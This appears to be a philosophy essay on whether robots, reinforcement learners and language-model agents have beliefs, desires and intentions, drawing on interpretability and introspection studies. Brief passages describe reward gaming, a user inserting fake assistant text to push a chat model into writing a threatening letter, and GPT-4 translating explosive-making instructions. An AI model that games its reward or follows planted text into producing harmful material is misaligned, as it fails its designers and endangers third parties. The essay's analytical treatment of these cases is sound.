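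Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, responds to a different argument, which the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker made in 1981. She argued that forming an intention means thinking "I shall do this" and endorsing the thought, which requires being able to think of oneself as oneself. Thinking about oneself under a description, such as "the killer of Laius", is not enough, because Oedipus could call for a search for the killer without realising that he was the killer. Baker held that no amount of information processing could give a computer this ability.

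Berkich thinks this asks too much even of people. If a caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger, he would waste time. Berkich prefers Davidson's causal account of action, on which an agent must have a belief about itself and what it will achieve by acting, but needn't think of itself as "I". A robot might meet this condition by representing its own position on a map.

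He also objects to Baker's picture of programming, which he compares to a toy car that follows a route set by the notches on a plastic disk. A robot that learns from its sensors is more like a car that cuts its own notches. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground and worked out their own routes.

Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits he has not shown that a machine can have beliefs and other attitudes. His argument therefore works better against Baker than against Searle, who would say that the rover's map is about Mars only because people use it as a map of Mars.

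### Set-points, motor commands and learned controllers

Another approach is to look at what a state does inside the system, regardless of who designed it. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) notes that many states shape what a system does without representing anything. The heart's contractions cause the blood to distribute oxygen, but they aren't an instruction to the blood. Ward uses the term "trigger" for a state that reliably produces one particular behaviour. She argues that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours.

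Saying that a state represents an outcome helps to explain how the outcome stays the same while the behaviour varies. For example, one state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead the monkey to grasp objects of different shapes, using different fingers and starting from different positions. Similarly, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. If a state always produced the same movement, simple cause and effect would be enough to explain it.

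A contribution is specific if small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. This excludes the brain states that keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, since they support many actions and aren't directed at throwing. It also lets Hauser exclude the water, because the water has no internal state that we could alter to send it somewhere else.

Ward discusses the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine, but not the thermostat, a similar device. The angle of the governor's spinning arms controls a valve through a fixed linkage. She denies that the angle represents how far the valve should open, because it can move the valve in only one way. The table applies her test to other machines.

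| State | Does changing it change the outcome in a specific way? | Can it work through different behaviours? | Directive representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-point of a thermostat that only controls a heater | Yes, a higher setting makes the room warmer | Hardly, since it only turns the heater on and off | Probably not |
| Set-point of a system that can heat, cool or open windows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
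| Motor command that turns one joint by ten degrees | Yes | No | No |
| Command to grasp, which the robot adapts to each object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Destination given to a learned controller | Yes | Yes, the robot takes whatever route is open | Yes |

The simple thermostat is a borderline case because we could count a long burst of heating and a short one as different behaviours. Ward considers the same problem for a heart that can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. She suggests that the purposes of an explanation might determine which behaviours count as different. But then whether a set-point represents anything would depend partly on our interests, which is close to what Searle says about machines. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward acknowledges that this idea needs more work.

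Her test also doesn't determine whether a state's direction of fit is its own or comes from the people who use it. A flashing yellow traffic light passes the test, because drivers can take care by slowing down, listening for other cars or holding a foot over the brake. But the light works only because drivers understand it. A heater responds to its set-point without anyone understanding it, so the set-point is a better candidate for having a direction of its own. However, the fact that a set-point of 20 degrees makes the heater come on doesn't establish that a room at 17 degrees is at fault rather than the set-point. That requires a standard, which some philosophers find in the state's function.

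### Functions from training and from use

Millikan derives a state's function from its history, and a network's internal states may likewise get their functions from whatever made training preserve them.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that present use matters more. An AI system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. The function of each part is whatever it contributes to this, even if nobody knows how the part works. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function because it made the concrete serve its purpose.

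The two kinds of function can give a state opposite directions of fit. Suppose a network has learned to predict how warm an office will be at nine each morning, and the manager later uses its output as the set-point for the heating. One morning the output is 20 degrees and the office is at 17. The output is too high according to the function it acquired in training, which is to match the office's temperature, but according to its deployment function, the office is too cold and should be warmed to match the output.

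*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* points out that researchers who study the inner workings of AI models usually want to explain how well the models do their current jobs. This is a good reason to prefer deployment functions when repairing the office heating. But deployment functions come from people's intentions, so any direction of fit that depends on them is derived in Searle's sense. Training is a more promising source of a direction that belongs to the machine, although people still choose what to train it for.

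### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning, a system observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a signal. It treats goals both as the agent's own desires and as those of its designer. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), standard models keep the representation of how things are separate from the reward function, which determines what is desirable. A designer typically specifies both in advance.

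The reward signal itself is a poor candidate for a directive state, because it arrives after the robot has acted and in effect indicates how well the action did by the designer's rule. That rule specifies what should happen, but it is the designer's directive rather than the robot's.

A value estimate is the system's estimate of how much reward will follow from an action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains such estimates using a program that learned to play Atari games as well as people do. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Nothing tells it the true value, so it corrects its estimate using

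error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose the delivery robot learns in this way, and its estimate for turning left at a junction is 2. It turns left, receives no reward and reaches a door, where its best action has an estimate of 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the robot raises its estimate for turning left. Over many deliveries, the reward for reaching the office also raises the estimates for the earlier steps that led there.

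A value estimate can therefore be mistaken. There is a fact about how much reward to expect after a left turn, given how the robot will act from then on, and the learning rule changes the estimate to fit this fact. The correction can also go wrong, because it relies on another estimate. If the door is permanently locked and the robot hasn't found out, raising the estimate for turning left takes it further from the truth.

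But the estimate also guides action, since the robot chooses the action with the highest value. This resembles Gregory's theory of desire, on which wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly describes the reward function as a thing in the world, and a learning process that keeps adjusting the agent's desires to match it.

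Accurate estimates don't guarantee that the robot does what its designer wants. If the designer rewards it for pressing the door button rather than delivering parcels, it may press the button all day without misjudging the reward. The mistake is then in the designer's reward rule. One might try to avoid relying on a designer by treating reward as the satisfaction of goals the agent has acquired for itself. But de Font Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress, because learning a goal already requires a target, which goals were supposed to provide.

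A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations. An entry such as "at the junction, turn left" always produces the same movement, so by Ward's test it is only a trigger. The whole policy may get parcels to office 12 from anywhere in the building, but it need not contain any single state we could change to send them to office 14.

R-Max, a system Butlin describes, plans with a learned model of its surroundings. It has one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward to expect in each situation. If an engineer moved the highest reward in the reward table from office 12 to office 14, a robot using R-Max would plan a route to office 14, provided it looked far enough ahead. The entry for the office therefore passes Ward's test. It can also be false, because the robot learned it from past rewards. So it seems to have two contents, as Millikan says of the bee dance. One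 is that this office brings a high reward, and the other is that the robot is to go there.

Butlin looks for goals in whole systems instead of single states. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. On this theory, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets is acting because an internal state that indicates red pellets has come to control its pecking. Dretske requires learning because otherwise even a thermostat would count as an agent. Butlin thinks this requirement is still too weak, because AlexNet, a network that learned to label pictures, would meet it. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it never learned to do one thing for the sake of another. A reinforcement learner does learn this, because it learns to choose actions for the rewards they make possible later. On Butlin's account, the reinforcement learner therefore has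 a goal and AlexNet does not, although AlexNet's parts have functions.

Butlin's view gives the robot a standard of success that doesn't depend on what its current users want. It also makes having a goal depend on the past. If engineers switch off the robot's learning after training, it still has its goal, because its past learning explains what it does. But if they train a second robot to copy the first one's moves, then on Butlin's view the copy has no goal, even if it delivers parcels equally well. This difference doesn't matter for predicting where the robots will go, but it does matter for judging whether they have failed. If both stop at a locked door, the original has failed to get what it learned to pursue, but the copy has still done what it learned to do, which is to move like the original.

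## Beliefs, desires and intentions in language-model agents

On Butlin's account, a robot that has only learned to copy another robot's moves has no goal of reaching an office. A language model starts out in a similar position. Its developers first train it to predict the next word (really the next token, which can be part of a word) in a huge amount of human-written text. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and training raises the probability of the word that actually comes next. At this stage the direction of fit seems to be purely mind-to-world. If the model predicts "sat" and the text has "slept", the prediction is wrong, and training changes the prediction.

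A model at this stage, called a base model, seems only to mirror text. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are harder to classify. Their developers train them further by having people or other models rate their answers and making the highly rated answers more likely. This training leads chat models to refuse some requests. Suppose a chat model refuses to help a man write a threatening letter to his neighbour. We could say that the model wants nobody to write the letter, or that it strongly predicts that the assistant, the character whose lines it produces, never writes such letters.

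### A desire or a prediction about a character

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to take the second reading seriously. It argues that a language model can infer what the writer of a text probably believes and wants, and that these inferences shape how the model continues the text. Given the start of a furious tenant's letter, a model may continue with a demand for the deposit, but it need not want the deposit itself, just as a novelist need not share the desires of her characters.

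One way to separate the two readings is to change the evidence about the character. Suppose the man inserts a passage into the conversation in which the assistant appears to have begun the letter. An agent that was only predicting the assistant's behaviour should now expect it to continue, while one that wanted to prevent the letter would have a reason to stop. Chat models can often stop after inserted text like this, because developers train them to resist it. But stopping doesn't show which reading is right, because a strong enough prediction that the assistant won't write the letter can also survive contrary evidence. The handshake robot's prediction does so when its prior has a high weight.

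Another test is whether the model finds new ways to achieve the same end. Suppose the man writes the letter himself and asks an agent to post it. An expectation about what the assistant writes wouldn't apply to this request, but a desire to protect the neighbour would. The model could instead be predicting a character who wants to protect the neighbour and so would refuse to post the letter. If the model predicts that character well enough, the two readings hardly differ on Michael Smith's account, which considers only what a state tends to do. Velleman could still ask whether the model regards the neighbour's safety as something to bring about, or only as something the character would bring about.

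### Evidence of beliefs and perceptions

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think there is good evidence for representation in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They argue that activations carry information about the world, affect the model's output, support reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from training, which is a process of selection.

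One of their main examples is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any description of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. It was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. In a further test, they left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data. The model played those games just as well as the others, so it can't simply have memorised them.

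Sceptics call language models "stochastic parrots" because their training rewards only the prediction of words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. Representing some physics, for example, helps to predict the next line of a physics textbook. This is a good answer to the claim that such training can't produce representations, but it doesn't show which attitude the model has towards what it represents. Someone who merely supposes that a square is black also represents it as black.

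Perception requires more than an accurate representation, because the thing perceived has to cause the representation. A text-only model has activations about cats because people saw cats and wrote about them, so its position is more like hearsay than sight. An agent with tools is in a better position, because when a coding agent opens a file, the file's contents cause the text it receives. If the agent instead guesses the contents from similar files and happens to be right, its representation is accurate but the file didn't cause it, as with the woman who dreamed of a yellow station wagon.

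A perceiver also has to distinguish what she sees from what she is thinking about. Researchers at Anthropic tested something like this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as bread, and added it to the activations of one of the company's Claude models as it read an unrelated sentence. They then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. Over 50 random pairs of sentences and words, every model they tested got both answers right far more often than chance. So the added concept doesn't simply replace the text. The results did depend on wording, and removing "Answer immediately" from the instructions seemed to make the strongest models much worse.

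### Whether language agents have desires

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. By contrast, in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of belief and desire, language agents already have both. These agents combine a language model with a program for storing memories and making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the inhabitant's observations to a "memory stream", and the language model rates their importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day.

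One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its planning. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. The agent seems to meet Robert Stalnaker's well-known definition of desire, which says that someone desires a thing if she tends to do what would help to achieve it if her beliefs were true.

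Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". The delivery robot kept its beliefs and goals in separate stores, which its code used differently. A memory stream can contain both kinds of sentence, so their directions of fit depend largely on how the language model responds to the word "desire".

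The main exceptions are theories that involve conscious experience. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, an agent that can't feel anything has no desires. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing involves dispositions to have experiences as well as dispositions to act and think. On his view, an unconscious agent with the right behaviour would be a borderline believer.

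Goldstein and Levinstein agree that coding agents appear to pursue goals, since these agents break a task into parts, test their work and try again when something fails. But they give several reasons for doubt. The user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of habits instead of a coherent set of desires. Most seriously, a small change in a question can produce very different behaviour.

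The first two reasons seem weak. Anscombe's shopper can use a list that his wife wrote, and he has still made a mistake if he brings home margarine when the list says butter. Lack of memory between sessions would limit how long a desire lasts, but a coding agent may need the desire only for the length of a task, and the Smallville agents do keep memories.

Instability is harder to explain away. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each conversation as a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This works if behaviour is stable within a conversation. They also consider whether a single goal, such as pleasing the user, could explain all the different answers. But almost any answer might be an attempt to please someone, so this goal would be hard to test for unless researchers could predict which answers it would produce.

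### A map, a goal and a useless key

An agent can fail because it has no stable goal, or because it pursues a goal using false beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through square grids towards a goal, one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The agent attempted each of 300 grids ten times and could see the whole grid as text.

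The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. We would expect it to take this necessary detour if it aimed to reach the goal.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the agent collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these attempts, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key.

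Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always override this association. That fits the idea that the model predicts what a game character would do, since such characters usually collect keys, but it fits equally well with the idea that training gave the model a weak desire for keys.

To look for beliefs, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their real positions, but often missed walls. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the map. These moves resemble those of a driver who takes a wrong turning because her map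 is out of date. Her mistake comes from a false belief about the roads, and she may still want to reach her destination just as much.

That figure should be compared with chance, because a random move will sometimes be right on the map too. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal. With few walls, 88.4 per cent of the wrong moves were right on the map, well above chance. In the mazes, where usually only one move is right, the figure was 37.4 per cent, which is much less impressive.

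There is also little evidence that the agent uses the map. When the researchers altered the activations to move the agent or the goal on the map, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the agent does.

### Planning a rhyme

An intention should have more influence over an agent's choices than a belief or a desire alone. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams explains how he looked for intentions inside language models. He lists five marks of intention, drawn largely from Bratman, and checks two kinds of internal state for them.

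Eric Todd and colleagues found the first kind, called function vectors, by giving models pairs of words such as "rich, poor" and "big, small", followed by a single word such as "up". The model continued with "down". They extracted an internal pattern that helps the model do this, and inserted the pattern while the model processed the word "common" with no examples. The model then produced "rare". The pattern seems to represent the task of finding opposites, and makes the model carry it out.

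The second kind comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. This feature made Claude more likely to end the second line with "rabbit", and suppressing it made that ending unlikely. The feature also influenced the words before "rabbit", so Claude was writing towards a word it had not yet produced.

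The table gives Williams's verdicts.

| Mark of intention | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to bring about what it represents | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distance in time | The state can concern later actions as well as the next one | Fairly strong, but it is unclear how far ahead |
| Abstraction | The state can leave details open | Fairly strong, but it is unclear how abstract |
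| Commitment | The state selects one course and resists reconsideration | Weakest |
| Planning | The state guides the choice of means and limits other choices | Fairly strong, mainly because of the rhyme |

Training complicates the question of whether a feature has a directive function. A base model learns by predicting the words of existing text, so the "rabbit" feature may have become established because it helped to predict other people's rhymes, even though it now helps Claude to write one. On a view like Millikan's, its proper function would then be descriptive. Later training, in which the model is rated on answers it writes, could give such a feature a directive function as well. The same feature may also be active while a model is only reading a prompt and has no output to direct.

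It is hard to call this commitment, because features for other endings, such as "habit", were active at the same time as "rabbit" and also influenced the line. The model assigns a probability to each possible word, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "rabbit" has a probability of 0.7 and "habit" has 0.2, the poem will usually end with "rabbit" but sometimes with "habit". Nina's desire for the concert no longer counted once she had decided on the theatre, whereas the model's alternatives can affect the outcome until the word appears.

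Williams wrote in an abstract on PhilPeople that models have representations that are "intention-like in many— perhaps surprising—respects" but differ importantly from human intentions. That seems right for the representations a model has before it chooses a word. Afterwards, the word stays in the text, and everything the model writes next has to follow it. If anything in the system settles what the model will do, it may be the text and not the activations.

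*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) is more sceptical, holding that random selection adds unpredictability but not authorship, and that producing output involves no endorsement or commitment. But a random choice can begin a commitment. Suppose Nina tosses a coin to decide between the play and the concert. The toss doesn't commit her to either, but buying a ticket and arranging her evening around the result would show that she is committed.

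A related dispute is whether the words a model produces mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models can't have even the implicit intentions that determine what an ambiguous word refers to. The "rabbit" feature doesn't rebut this argument, because it could select the word without selecting a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that models only transmit text, as printing presses do. They defend the idea that even new text could inherit its meaning from what people wrote, a form of derived intentionality, but argue that the view has trouble explaining cases in which a model seems to refer to something new.

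### Disowning a word

In another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind. In place of its answer, they filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if Claude had written it. They then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude normally answered that it was an accident.

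When the researchers planted the "bread" pattern in Claude's activations before the forced answer, Claude became more likely to accept the word as intended, sometimes inventing a reason why it had come to mind. Planting the pattern afterwards, while Claude was reading the question about its answer, had no similar effect. The researchers tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had another Claude model judge whether each reply disowned the word. Planting the pattern beforehand had the greatest effect in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, though many others showed the effect to some degree.

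This suggests that Claude checks "bread" against an earlier state of its own, as well as judging whether the word suits the sentence. People can use the same check to tell a slip of the tongue from a deliberate remark. The researchers nevertheless describe this kind of self-knowledge as highly unreliable.

It's also unclear whether the earlier state was an intention. Searle's causal condition requires that an intention to say "bread" cause the speaker to say it. The planted pattern didn't cause the word, because the researchers would have inserted "bread" anyway. Claude is in the position of someone who plans to raise her arm at noon, has it pulled up by a rope at exactly that moment, and mistakenly says that she raised it. So the experiment is evidence that Claude can compare an output with an earlier state, but not that it can tell whether the state produced the output.

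### A causal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that can be applied without looking inside a model. (Francis Rhys Ward is not the Ward who proposed the test for directive representations.) Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

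Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. The insurance is worth 100 to him, the garage is worth 40, and he doesn't care about the car, so burning the garage gives him 60 and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the insurance company were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 100 and he wouldn't burn it, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still burn it. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn.

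In simplified notation, where π is what the agent does, π′ is an alternative, U is how good the result is for the agent and O is the outcome, the main condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with O fixed as it would be under π]

A further condition excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The expected values depend on the agent's own beliefs, so the nephew who runs over a pedestrian without believing that the man is his uncle does not intentionally kill his uncle.

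When a system's beliefs and values are unknown, Ward and colleagues test its intentions by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether its behaviour changes. One program had learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it still went to the end, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for going there. In another case, a user told the language model GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised aspirin. By this test, its first answer was intended to get him an ambulance.

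The test can give odd results with language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Telling GPT-4 that the user already had this knowledge changed its behaviour, so a simple application of the test implies that it had translated the text in order to teach him. The extra sentence more likely drew attention to the danger. The wording used to tell a language model that an outcome is certain can itself affect the model's behaviour.

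The definition partly separates intending from desiring. It explains why I can't intend a sunny day, since none of my actions affects the weather. It also identifies which of the outcomes an agent wants were its reasons for acting. But it requires intended outcomes to be desired, and Ward and colleagues explicitly set aside intentions for the future. It therefore doesn't capture the difference that mattered to Bratman, between the friend who has decided to fly home on Sunday and the one who only wants to, because until Sunday there is no flight to apply it to.

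### Whether a written plan is an intention

Coding agents are a better place to look for that difference, because they often write a list of steps and then follow it. The list stays in the agent's context, the text that the model receives each time it produces something new. It can rule out some options and raise questions about means, as Nina's plan did. But in a typical BDI program, the code keeps stored intentions fixed until something triggers reconsideration. A language model receives its plan as text alongside the user's requests and the results of its own work, and nothing guarantees that it will give the plan special weight.

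Anscombe's shopping list suggests a test of how an agent uses its plan. Suppose the plan includes running a set of checks, and the agent notices at the end that it hasn't run them. If it goes back and runs them, it is using the plan as the shopper uses his list, to guide what he does. If it removes the checks from the plan only because it didn't run them, it is using the plan as the detective uses his list, to record what the shopper did.

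Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how written reasoning affects a single decision. They again used GPT-OSS-20B, on a grid with a key and a locked door. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers made it choose a move immediately to see which one it favoured. Over 1,276 decisions, the favoured move changed an average of six times per decision and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

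In 753 of these decisions, the text also contained an explicit statement of the choice. The favourite had almost always stopped changing before that statement, usually hundreds of tokens earlier. In this respect, the statement looks more like a report of a decision than the decision itself.

But the text also has a strong effect on the move. The researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, then made the model choose again. It switched every time if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the first choice only 9.6 per cent of the time. Adding a pattern to the activations to steer the model towards a target move worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than adding a random pattern.

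This looks like poor commitment, since a person who had made up her mind would normally want a reason to change it. But the added sentence appeared in the model's own reasoning, where it would read like the model's latest conclusion rather than someone else's advice. The researchers also made the model choose straight after the sentence, so it had no chance to correct the mistake. The experiment shows that the text can direct the move, but not that the agent would have abandoned its choice if it had kept reasoning.

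Okcu and colleagues call the point at which the favourite stops changing "action commitment", but this is a weaker kind of commitment than Bratman's. They identify the point by looking back over the whole text, and a preference can stay the same without anything keeping it fixed. Their agent also received no record of its earlier moves, so it had no written plan to keep from one move to the next. It had to work out its route again at each step, like the cautious agents in Tileworld.

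Over a long task, an agent may gradually stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. The agent that wandered towards a useless key shows that something irrelevant can draw a model away from its instructions, but that example covers only a few steps. To test whether a written plan prevents drift, researchers could give an agent a plan early in a long task and then add different kinds of text. The agent should keep to its plan when the text is irrelevant, and normally also when it suggests a slightly better alternative that would take a long time to assess. It should drop the plan if it learns that the user has cancelled the task. Carrying on anyway would be blind commitment, whereas an agent that changed its plan after every message would have hardly any commitment to it.

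### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein expect progress to come partly from looking inside models, because researchers have much better access to a network's activations than to a person's brain. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that such access is enough to identify beliefs, desires or intentions. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be detecting what experts generally believe, or what sounds reasonable, since most of the sentences used to train it would be labeled the same way under all three criteria. Friedman and Duede mention a truth probe that worked on affirmative sentences but failed on sentences containing "not".

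Even a good probe for truth might not find beliefs. Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A woman planning a renovation may accept that the work will cost the highest figure the builder mentioned, so that she doesn't run out of money, while believing that it will cost less. When she budgets, she uses the accepted figure much as she would use a belief. But if the stakes change, as when a friend offers her a bet on the final cost, she will go by what she believes.

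Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should test how a model behaves in many different circumstances, and use those tests alongside internal evidence. For the agent on the grid, researchers could penalize bumping into a wall in some trials but not in others. If the agent treated a doubtful square as a wall only when collisions were penalized, it would be accepting that a wall was there rather than believing it.

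The internal evidence still adds information. Arghal and colleagues found that the agent tended to move toward the useless key by watching where it went, without using a probe. But they couldn't have told from the moves alone which wrong turns would have been correct if the map they decoded from the model were accurate.
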